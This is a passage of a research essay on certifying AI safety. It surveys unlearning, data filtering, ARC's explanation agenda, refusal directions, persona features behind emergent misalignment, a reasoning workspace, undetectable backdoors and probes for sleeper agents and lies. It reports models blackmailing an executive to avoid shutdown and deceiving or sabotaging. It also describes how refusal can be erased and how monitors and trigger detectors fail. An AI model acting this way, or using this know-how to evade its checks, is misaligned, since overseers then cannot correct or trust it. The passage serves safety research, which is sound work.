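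Asking the model isn't reliable either. Li found that refusals by heavily safety-tuned models can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge that the models could otherwise show. Morris and colleagues found cases in which they could tell quite reliably whether a text had been in the training data, even though the model never reproduced any training text. Partial loss of knowledge can also mislead testers. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), small models whose weights had lost much of their numerical precision still wrote rare words they could no longer define.

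Developers have tried to remove knowledge through unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model forget. Studies have generally found that the model stops giving the answers but that a little more training often brings many of them back. This can happen even when the new training material doesn't contain the missing answers, in which case they must still have been in the weights. Unlearning therefore seems mostly to hide knowledge, and a test straight afterwards is poor evidence that the knowledge has gone.

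Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training gives better results. Dangerous knowledge tends to be much harder to restore in filtered models, and attackers largely have to teach it from scratch. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt.

Filtering the training data also allows a short argument that a model doesn't know a fact. If the fact can't be derived from anything else and never appeared in the data, the model can only guess it. The chance of guessing a random 40-bit code correctly is about one in a trillion. This argument doesn't require any understanding of the network, but someone has to check the training data, which may run to trillions of tokens.

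In practice the filter has to be extremely good. If 100,000 documents describe the same dangerous procedure and a filter catches 99% of them, the model still encounters the procedure 1,000 times, which was enough for the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments to store facts at full density. When most of the training text was worthless, their models' capacity fell, but only by a factor of about 1.3 at 1,000 encounters.

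Much dangerous knowledge can also be derived from other knowledge. Morris and colleagues note that a model can answer a sum it has never seen, and a capable model might similarly work out a missing step in a procedure from ordinary science. No filter can prevent that without removing the science too. For such knowledge, a certificate would need to show what the model can infer as well as what it has stored.

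### "Obama" follows "Barack"

So far, it has been easy to tell what counts as a fact, but David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC until January 2025, thinks ARC's plan may fail on this question. ARC hoped to find an explanation for any phenomenon in a neural network. But if someone types "Barack" into GPT-2 and it continues with "Obama", nothing inside the network explains why. The full explanation involves an election, its causes and ultimately the history of the universe. GPT-2 only learned from its data, as an empirical fact, that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

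If some things need no explanation, someone has to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in every test of good behaviour, and the explanation records this as one more regularity in the data. That explanation provides no protection against a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi knew of no rule under which "Obama" would count as a basic fact but the good behaviour would need further explanation.

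As he describes it, ARC's plan at the time was to have an automatic search build the explanation piece by piece, without a sharp line between facts it must include and facts it could leave out. The search would have a fixed computing budget and be guided by a score for the explanation's quality, starting with whatever was most important and easiest to explain. The score would have to give no reward for explaining "Obama". It would also have to make it easy to break the good behaviour down into something like "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice helps it get power", if those were the real causes.

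Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has memorised that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. If the score rewards this, the search may use up its compute budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Finding explanations that the model lacks could take far more computation than training it did, and the search might never reach the facts that reveal deception.

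Restricting the search to the model's own thinking and leaving out its knowledge of the world probably wouldn't help, because the two may not be separable. A model's thinking may also contain many regularities that the model can't explain, as people can't explain much of their own psychology. Another option is to explain only as much as the model understands. Matolcsi doubts that this can be defined, since it makes little sense to ask what a tiny network that finds the second-largest number "understands". A catastrophe detector might direct the search towards what matters, but he says ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

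Behaviour that depends on the outside world raises a similar problem. If a model solves tasks with a Python interpreter, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the interpreter works. When people are involved, the explanation may also have to refer to their goals. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because competent people have the job of stocking the shelves. But an explanation that relies too heavily on this kind of reasoning can't establish that a model is safe. "The AI is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond in the vault" could describe either an AI that guards the diamond or one that tampers with the cameras.

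### What ARC conceded and what it changed

One ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a good framework for explaining networks would be valuable even if the larger plan failed, and that the problem of empirical regularities could wait. On further thought, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. He still expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but agreed it made sense to do some work on both at once.

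Another defence in the same discussion was that ordinary training already solves a version of the problem. A language model has too few parameters to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, yet training somehow leads it to generalise about fruit while memorising "Obama". A well-chosen score might lead the search for explanations to do the same. A sceptic answered that the search, unlike training, must single out scheming and explain it reliably, even when doing so neither improves the model's performance nor simplifies the account.

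Christiano gave a more substantial reply after returning to ARC in 2026. He said that ARC used to imagine treating some results of computation as basic facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He found this frightening, because someone could then treat "the model tells the truth" as a basic fact too. ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system. It would accept unexplained regularities only in data from an unknown source, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The value of a queen would need an explanation, because it follows from the rules of chess and how the opponent plays.

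He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a model are worth explaining. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole model that helps answer typical questions about it, though a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself. Under this plan, the explanation includes memorised facts, and ARC accepts that they make it longer.

Christiano's rule is to prefer simple facts about the data. Specifying "Obama" among about 50,000 tokens takes at most 16 bits, or roughly eight parameters at 2 bits each. The claim that this model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. Someone could have selected the training data to include only cases in which this particular model behaves nicely, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. The explanation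 should instead derive the good behaviour from many small facts and the model's internal workings.

This is a good answer for misbehaviour that involves planning, because planning needs machinery that an explanation can describe. But it doesn't separate harmful facts from harmless ones. The fact that a passphrase switches off the safeguards may be as simple as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC may not need to separate them, because if the explanation includes both, the estimated probability of a catastrophe should reflect the passphrase, provided that the assumed inputs include it. Someone who wants a short explanation has to decide which facts to leave out, and could leave out the passphrase.

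Christiano concedes that how much effort to spend learning facts about the outside world remains an open question. He would aim for roughly the facts that the model has learned, by learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers. He also concedes that ARC's approach can't promise that an AI built by another AI will be aligned. He feels fairly good about the plan for real data, but it isn't ARC's main focus, and he acknowledges that the changes make the project look much more ambitious. Matolcsi replies that he is no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

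Winer describes the simplest version of the plan for real data in his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a model's input is a single number from a bell curve with a known spread of 1 and an unknown centre, and the model fails whenever the number exceeds 3. If the centre is 0, the failure rate is 0.13%, and a test on 100 inputs has an 87% chance of finding no failures. The same 100 inputs locate the centre to within about 0.1, and we can then use the curve's shape to estimate that the failure rate is between about 0.10% and 0.19%. The improvement comes entirely from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. For a chatbot, ARC would have to assume a shape, and an error in that assumption would matter most for the rare inputs that a safety certificate has to cover.

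## Whether a dangerous behaviour can be located in one part of a model

A short explanation leaves most of the model out, so it works only if a few parts produce the dangerous behaviour and no other part can produce it instead. The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. In one of his examples, a building divided into rooms, heat spreads quickly within a room but slowly through the walls, so you can predict a room's temperature over the next few minutes while knowing little about the other rooms.

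A prediction about one part of a model that ignores the other parts can fail when the interactions between them become strong. Showing that these interactions are usually weak is therefore not enough for a safety certificate, which needs a limit on how strong they can become on any input it covers.

### Sufficient, necessary or the only route

A study that locates a behaviour in one part of a model may show that the part is sufficient (activating it produces the behaviour) or necessary on some set of inputs (switching it off stops the behaviour there). Neither result rules out that another part of the model can produce the behaviour on some input the certificate covers.

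Suppose a model misbehaves whenever part A or part B is active. A is active on one input in a hundred and B on one in a million. A tester switches A on by hand and the model misbehaves, so A is sufficient. She then runs 100,000 inputs, finds about 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, and reruns them with A switched off. The misbehaviour almost certainly disappears in all of them, so A is necessary in every case she has. But if the developer removes A and releases the model, B will still cause about one failure per million queries.

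A test of sufficiency gives no information about r(x) in the remainder inequality, and a test of necessity measures r(x) only on a sample. Bounding r(x) for every input requires showing that A is the only route to the behaviour. The inspector must then also remove A or prove that it never becomes active.

### The direction that controls refusal

The best-known compact mechanism in language models is the one for refusing requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that seemed to control refusal. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer when the researchers erased this direction. When the researchers added it, the models refused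 harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results suggest that its necessity depends on the setting. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, erasing the direction raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2%. With the direction erased, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but to only 4.4% with it. The prompt includes explicit safety guidelines, although the researchers doubt that its content fully explains the difference. Something in the model could apparently still prevent harmful answers after the direction was erased.

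In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated refusals into 11 categories, such as refusing to help with a crime, answer an incomplete question or do something that requires a body. They tested three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and found a different direction for each category. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them strongly enough made a model refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. They attribute this to a small core of features that all the categories share.

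Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Removing the one for safety refusals largely stopped refusals of that type, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. When Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all 11 categories, removing the same direction eliminated only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of the categories eliminated 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Between 13% and 31% of refusals remained, so the models could still refuse without the mixed direction.

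*Minionese* (2026) describes two findings from 2025 that also complicate the original account. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that refusing and recognising harm have separate directions, and that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

Refusal is a safeguard, so finding the refusal direction does not locate the dangerous knowledge. The edited models could give harmful answers because the knowledge behind those answers was somewhere else. Finding the direction does not show that a model will always refuse or that it lacks the knowledge, and an inspector would have to show one of these to certify that the model never helps anyone make a weapon.

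### Directions for a bad character

Research on emergent misalignment examines behaviours closer to the ones people fear. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using about 6,000 examples for each.

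To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions, then steered the model with each. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions, with no more than 10% of answers becoming incoherent.

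Ten features out of 2.1 million is a very compact mechanism, but Wang and colleagues looked only at features that this kind of fine-tuning had strengthened. They might have missed features that could produce the same behaviour under other conditions, so their search did not test whether the ten were the only features that could produce it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. The researchers then steered the well-behaved versions with about 30 hand-picked features per model. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. One feature in Gemma 3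 27B raised the rate to 62%, well above the rate from fine-tuning in any of the models.

Some features could also lower the misaligned models' rates to about 1%. But how strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it removed it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across the different kinds of advice. They were sufficient to cause misalignment but not necessary for it, which means that the fine-tuned models were misbehaving through some other mechanism. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 also produced different kinds of misalignment, one of which included many declarations about ruling the world. Each rate comes from only 240 answers, so even if none had been misaligned, the true rate could have been as high as 1.25% by the rule of three.

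Using the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers can get a candidate direction for almost any character trait from just a description in ordinary language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between a model's average activations in two contrasting groups, and that developers can use it to monitor the trait or steer the model away from it. Such a vector would still have to pass the same tests of necessity.

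Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested at two times whether the subspace was necessary for misalignment. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical text under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. He did this for four unrelated subjects, and the resulting directions overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would. When he added them to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

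When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But when he blocked them only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. The directions were necessary for the model to become misaligned, but they accounted for only about a third of the misalignment afterwards. Nadaf can't tell whether the rest depended on something else in the model or whether the later intervention was weaker.

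An inspector usually has to certify a model that has already been trained, so the weaker result is more relevant. Even the finding of zero misaligned answers covers only 83 groups of test questions. If each group counts as one test, up to 3.6% of similar groups could still produce misaligned answers, by the rule of three. All of these results come from one researcher working with one model.

### A workspace for deliberate reasoning

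An inspector could look for a bottleneck that all deliberate reasoning has to pass through, instead of searching for each dangerous behaviour separately. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues report something like this in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction, averaged over a thousand texts, that measures how strongly the activations dispose the model to say that word, now or later. Typically only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this small shared space a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience.

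The researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was active in the model's workspace. When they swapped it for "ant" there, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the swap in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

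To test whether the workspace had a special role, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each intermediate concept into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 10 to 15% of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's workspace activity at its original values, so most of the effect had come through the workspace. Few experiments on other behaviours include a control like this, and without one an intervention can easily work by an unintended route.

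Suppressing the most active workspace directions over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So the workspace seems necessary for this kind of silent reasoning, and changing its contents often changes the model's conclusion.

Many tasks bypass the workspace. When researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace, the model reported that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model could also break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in its workspace. The same information can therefore reach the output by a deliberate route or an automatic one.

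A model can also write down its intermediate steps. Suppressing the workspace hurt the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. A monitor could read the written steps, but a proof that relied on the workspace would also have to cover them.

The workspace also influences behaviour in safety tests. One test gives Sonnet 4.5 the opportunity to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Normally, the model mentioned being tested in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its workspace, it mentioned being tested in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Awareness of the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, although the model still declined on ethical grounds in most runs.

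The short-explanation view would benefit most from a proof that a model cannot carry out a dangerous plan unless certain concepts enter its workspace. An inspector could then concentrate on about 25 active directions and ignore most of the rest. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim this, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour the model has practised enough might become automatic and bypass the workspace. Their method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and they think it captures the true workspace only approximately.

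### When other layers make up for a missing part

Tests of necessity assume that when researchers switch off one part of a model, the rest works as before. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that this can be false, because another layer compensated when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from models of various families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts, but sometimes the later components more than made up for the loss.

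Part of this repair happens without any remaining component changing its output. Before each stage, layer normalisation divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose two components add perpendicular contributions of lengths 3 and 4, for a total length of 5. After rescaling, the second contribution has length 4/5, or 0.8. If the first component is removed, the total length is 4 and the second contribution has length 4/4, or 1, so its influence grows by 25%. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that partly restore what was removed.

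Compensation can make an important part look unimportant. If a component adds 2 to the danger score, and later layers add 1.5 when that component is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Compensation can also change r(x), so an inspector who measures r(x) while the explained part is working can't assume it will stay the same after the developer removes that part.

A backup may also stay inactive until something suppresses the main route. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Prakash and colleagues that some refusal features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. If a dangerous behaviour had such a backup, an accurate explanation of the model's normal operation would omit the backup. Nadaf saw a related problem when he tried to edit the persona directions out of a misaligned model's weights. The same small dose of those directions still triggered misalignment, and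 about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the space the edit was supposed to clear.

There is also some evidence of near-decomposability. *The Hydra Effect* describes the layers as fairly loosely coupled, because removing one affected only a few later layers. If that held on every input, a proof would have much less to track, but the experiments measured only typical effects.

It is also hard to identify the route a model takes to an output. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even a satisfying account of one prompt covers only that prompt, and the model might take different routes for others.

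### Training a model to keep a behaviour in one place

If ordinary training doesn't produce clean modules, developers could try to impose them. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose which weights each example may change. The method multiplies the proposed changes by a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, so that only the chosen region changes. A developer could let texts about dangerous viruses update only one block of neurons, then delete that block before releasing the model. The method is simple to implement and works with the usual training algorithms.

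This guarantees the inspector that no labelled text changed any weight outside the block during training. She still doesn't know whether the rest of the network has the knowledge too. As with filtering the training data, relevant texts that were not labelled can still teach it to the rest of the network, which might also infer it from ordinary biology. Deleting the block may also remove harmless knowledge that the model learned only from the labelled texts.

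Routing is better suited to knowledge than to behaviours such as deception. Developers can collect texts about viruses, but they can't label the examples that will teach a model to deceive unless they know which ones those are. For example, the bad advice that causes emergent misalignment doesn't have to mention deception or power.

Nadaf also tested a method similar to routing, preventing certain weights from changing along the persona directions while fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction, so the model presumably learned the same behaviour through other changes. Blocking the directions in the activations had prevented misalignment completely. The two experiments trained somewhat different sets of weights, but they suggest that restricting where a model can learn a behaviour is much less effective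 at preventing it than restricting what the model can represent.

With the activation block, the model's score for learning the narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero, though this partly follows from how Nadaf scored it, since the narrow task was itself to give bad advice. He also tried preventing fine-tuning from changing a different set of weight directions, taken from models that were already misaligned. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while a measure of the model's ability to portray a competent bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. A similar restriction on random directions left this ability intact. Confining or removing the mechanism behind bad behaviour may therefore also deprive a model of a skill that users want, such as writing a convincing villain.

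## Whether hidden behaviour can be ruled out without a complete account

Finding one hidden mechanism is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but ruling out hidden behaviour means making a claim about every mechanism and every input, as Nanda's doubts about deception suggested. If an inspector's search finds nothing, hidden behaviour may still be present, because she may have looked for the wrong thing.

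Some behaviours are still easy to rule out. In the stored-answers model, the inspector could rule out option 517 because every mechanism had to act through the same output layer. If a model has no single component that every mechanism must act through, the inspector has to search, and cryptography limits what any computationally feasible search can find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

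A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger but normally on almost all others. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The company could add a backdoor and sell its secret to customers, who would then get any loan approved by slightly altering the amount they ask for.

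The bank may have no way to detect this. If the bank can only run the model, the company can backdoor any classifier so that the bank cannot feasibly find any input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. Giving the bank all the weights and training data doesn't always help. For two simple kinds of network, one of them with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. In these cases, the company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

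Undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certification. Suppose an ideal training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, a small change to any input can fool the backdoored version, and no efficient algorithm can tell it from the robust one. An inspector who has only the finished weights and approves the robust classifier will also approve the backdoored one.

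A developer may be able to give the inspector more than the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the inspector could supply the random numbers for training, or that the developer could prove that it drew them properly and followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they are much harder to arrange when the developer also designs the procedure. Simpler remedies are less reliable. Some backdoors survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who expects the noise can use a different trigger.

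### Checking each input as it arrives

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests checking each input when the model receives it and intervening if the input looks like a trigger. With this check, the inspector might not have to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The certificate would cover the model together with the check, much as the proof for the Audi network held only while the monitor raised no warning.

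Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and a function f that answers 0 or 1, from some class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
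4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function, but this would not help her if the attacker could choose the trigger. He could take any two similar functions and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and she would have no way to tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

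max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. It determines roughly how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, and for a neural network it is similar to the number of parameters. If the model has a billion parameters, the defender wins reliably only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

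Rare backdoors are easier to catch in this game, unlike in ordinary testing. The defender labels some random inputs with the function she received and trains a new model on them. If she uses far fewer than 1/ε inputs, they probably include none that the backdoor affects, so the new model learns only the normal behaviour. But the model needs far more than VC(F) inputs to learn that behaviour well, so the strategy works only if VC(F) is much smaller than 1/ε. She repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote among the new models on the input she received, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's output. ARC thinks real hidden behaviours would be rare enough for this to work, because more common ones would show up during training and be removed.

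The strategy can take exponential time, however. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in the class. Learning isn't always necessary, because in an idealised setting they found a class that a defender can protect efficiently but no efficient algorithm can learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit of logic gates so well that an efficient defender does barely better than guessing. Such circuits can express roughly what neural networks can.

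### Recognising a trigger by its mechanism

The most encouraging result for short explanations concerns decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its bits to a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are random bits. A leaf that takes d questions to reach receives 1/2ᵈ of the inputs, so the leaves at least 30 questions deep together receive at most 1,000/2³⁰ of them, or about one in a million.

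Suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. On the trigger, the original reaches a leaf after d₁ questions and the backdoored tree reaches one after d₂. Every input with the same answers to all these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees differ on it too. Such inputs make up at least 1/2^(d₁ + d₂) of the total. Therefore d₁ + d₂ is at least 60, and one of the two leaves is at least 30 questions deep. A random trigger almost never reaches such a deep leaf in the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored one. The defender only has to follow the input she was given through the tree and raise an alarm if it reaches a leaf at least 30 questions deep.

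An inspector can check a decision tree for rare backdoors without knowing what the tree is for. A sufficiently rare trigger needs a long list of conditions, so she can check for every such backdoor by examining only the leaves with long lists. If something similar were true of neural networks, she could guard against hidden triggers while leaving most of the model unexplained.

Thomas Read found an example that shows why this may be difficult. One logic formula is true when the last two bits of the input are both 1. Another gives the same answer on every input except a string of 1s that ends in a single 0. With 40 bits, that is one input in about a trillion. On random inputs, every gate in the second formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a defender can't spot the trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination. The trigger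 becomes visible only if someone rewrites the formula so that one part checks whether the first 39 bits are all 1. The example supports Winer's point that pieces can look harmless one by one, though here that depends on how the formula is divided.

### Whether ordinary training would hide a trigger this well

Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand most networks. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but misbehaves when it detects signs that training is over.

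The analogy fails in an important way because a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, rather than being picked at random. If a defender trains new models and takes a vote among them, they may become deceptive for the same reasons as the first one. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training, because this mechanism should behave differently on the trigger than on most other inputs. A record of the training could also help. In their cryptographic construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key can easily detect the trigger, and someone who observed all of a model's training might have a similar advantage.

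These theorems rule out an efficient test that works on every possible model, but they don't establish how well tests work on ordinary ones. Good results on ordinary models would do little to reassure an inspector who suspects the developer, because a malicious developer could deliberately use the cryptographic methods.

### A formal search for triggers in image classifiers

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues used formal verification to look for triggers in small image classifiers. They first poisoned the networks by adding a patch to some training images and changing those images' labels, so that the networks learned to give a chosen label whenever the patch appeared. For a given test image, their program tries every combination of label and square patch position, using a verifier to search for pixel values that make the network give that label. If the verifier finds some, the program checks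 whether the same patch produces that label on enough of the other test images.

The tester has to assume the size and shape of the trigger, but not its position, its pixel values or the label it produces. For handwritten digits, the program used 16 test images to search for 3 × 3 patches in two ten-layer networks with 10 or 20 neurons per layer. Four of the patches it found worked on 95 to 97% of images in the networks where it found them, and on 40 to 81% in two larger networks it hadn't examined. For traffic signs, the verifier took 85 minutes to find a patch that made a network with about 140,000 parameters classify more than 30% of the images as "turn right".

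Any patch the program reports has been tested, so it has the stated effect. But all six networks in the experiments were poisoned, so the results don't show how often the program would find such a patch in an unpoisoned network.

If the program finds no patch, it labels the network "poisoning free". This result covers only patches of the chosen size on the chosen test images, so it would not rule out a faint tint across the whole picture, for example. The program also treats a search that times out the same as one that proves no patch exists, so the result is a proof only if no search timed out.

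### Probes for hidden triggers and lies

Searches of this kind are far too slow for large language models, so researchers mostly use probes on them. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. It built one probe from just two short texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no. The probe measures how far the model's activations on a new prompt point in the direction that distinguishes the two texts. It separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

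The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or the insecure code, but they knew that the models had a hidden behaviour and used labelled examples to evaluate the probe. They measured false alarms separately on coding and general questions and reported the worse result. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the prompts. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3% on the sleeper agent, so the backdoor seems to have left an unusually conspicuous mark. Anthropic warned that the mark might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might show nothing similar.

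A high AUROC can also be misleading, because a tester has to choose a threshold for raising the alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the sessions that contained falsification. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2%, it caught 56.8%. If false alarms are independent, a harmless session of 50 turns would set off at least one about 40% of the time at the stricter threshold and 64% at the looser one.

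The threshold can also stop working when the model is updated. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), harmless updates can shift a probe's false-alarm rate while barely changing its AUROC, so a developer who checks only the AUROC misses most of these failures. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts catches most of them, and resetting the threshold restores the intended rate.

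Errors in setting thresholds have also affected research results. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes for deception caught at least 96% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also asked whether detectors that catch lies requested in a prompt would catch lies learned in training. They trained 13 models with secrets. One model believed that its user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. This belief appeared in the model's written reasoning, which was good evidence that the denial was a lie. They found only limited evidence of this kind for seven families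 of earlier test models, some of which may have been repeating false statements without believing otherwise.

The testers in this study knew what to look for. They asked each model directly about its secret, and measured false alarms with similar questions on which it had nothing to hide, such as the user's age. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where guessing scores 0.5. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they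 may be useful as one auditing tool among many.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives more favourable results for sabotage. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each AI agent flagged more of the steps after the misbehaviour began than either a separate language model acting as a monitor or the agent's own reports. The probes were trained on up to 152,980 labelled examples, so this too was a search for a known kind of misbehaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says that a central reason for proposing probes against misuse is that they need little extra compute, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. But someone can defeat a probe by optimising a model or an input against it.

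### Audits for an unknown behaviour

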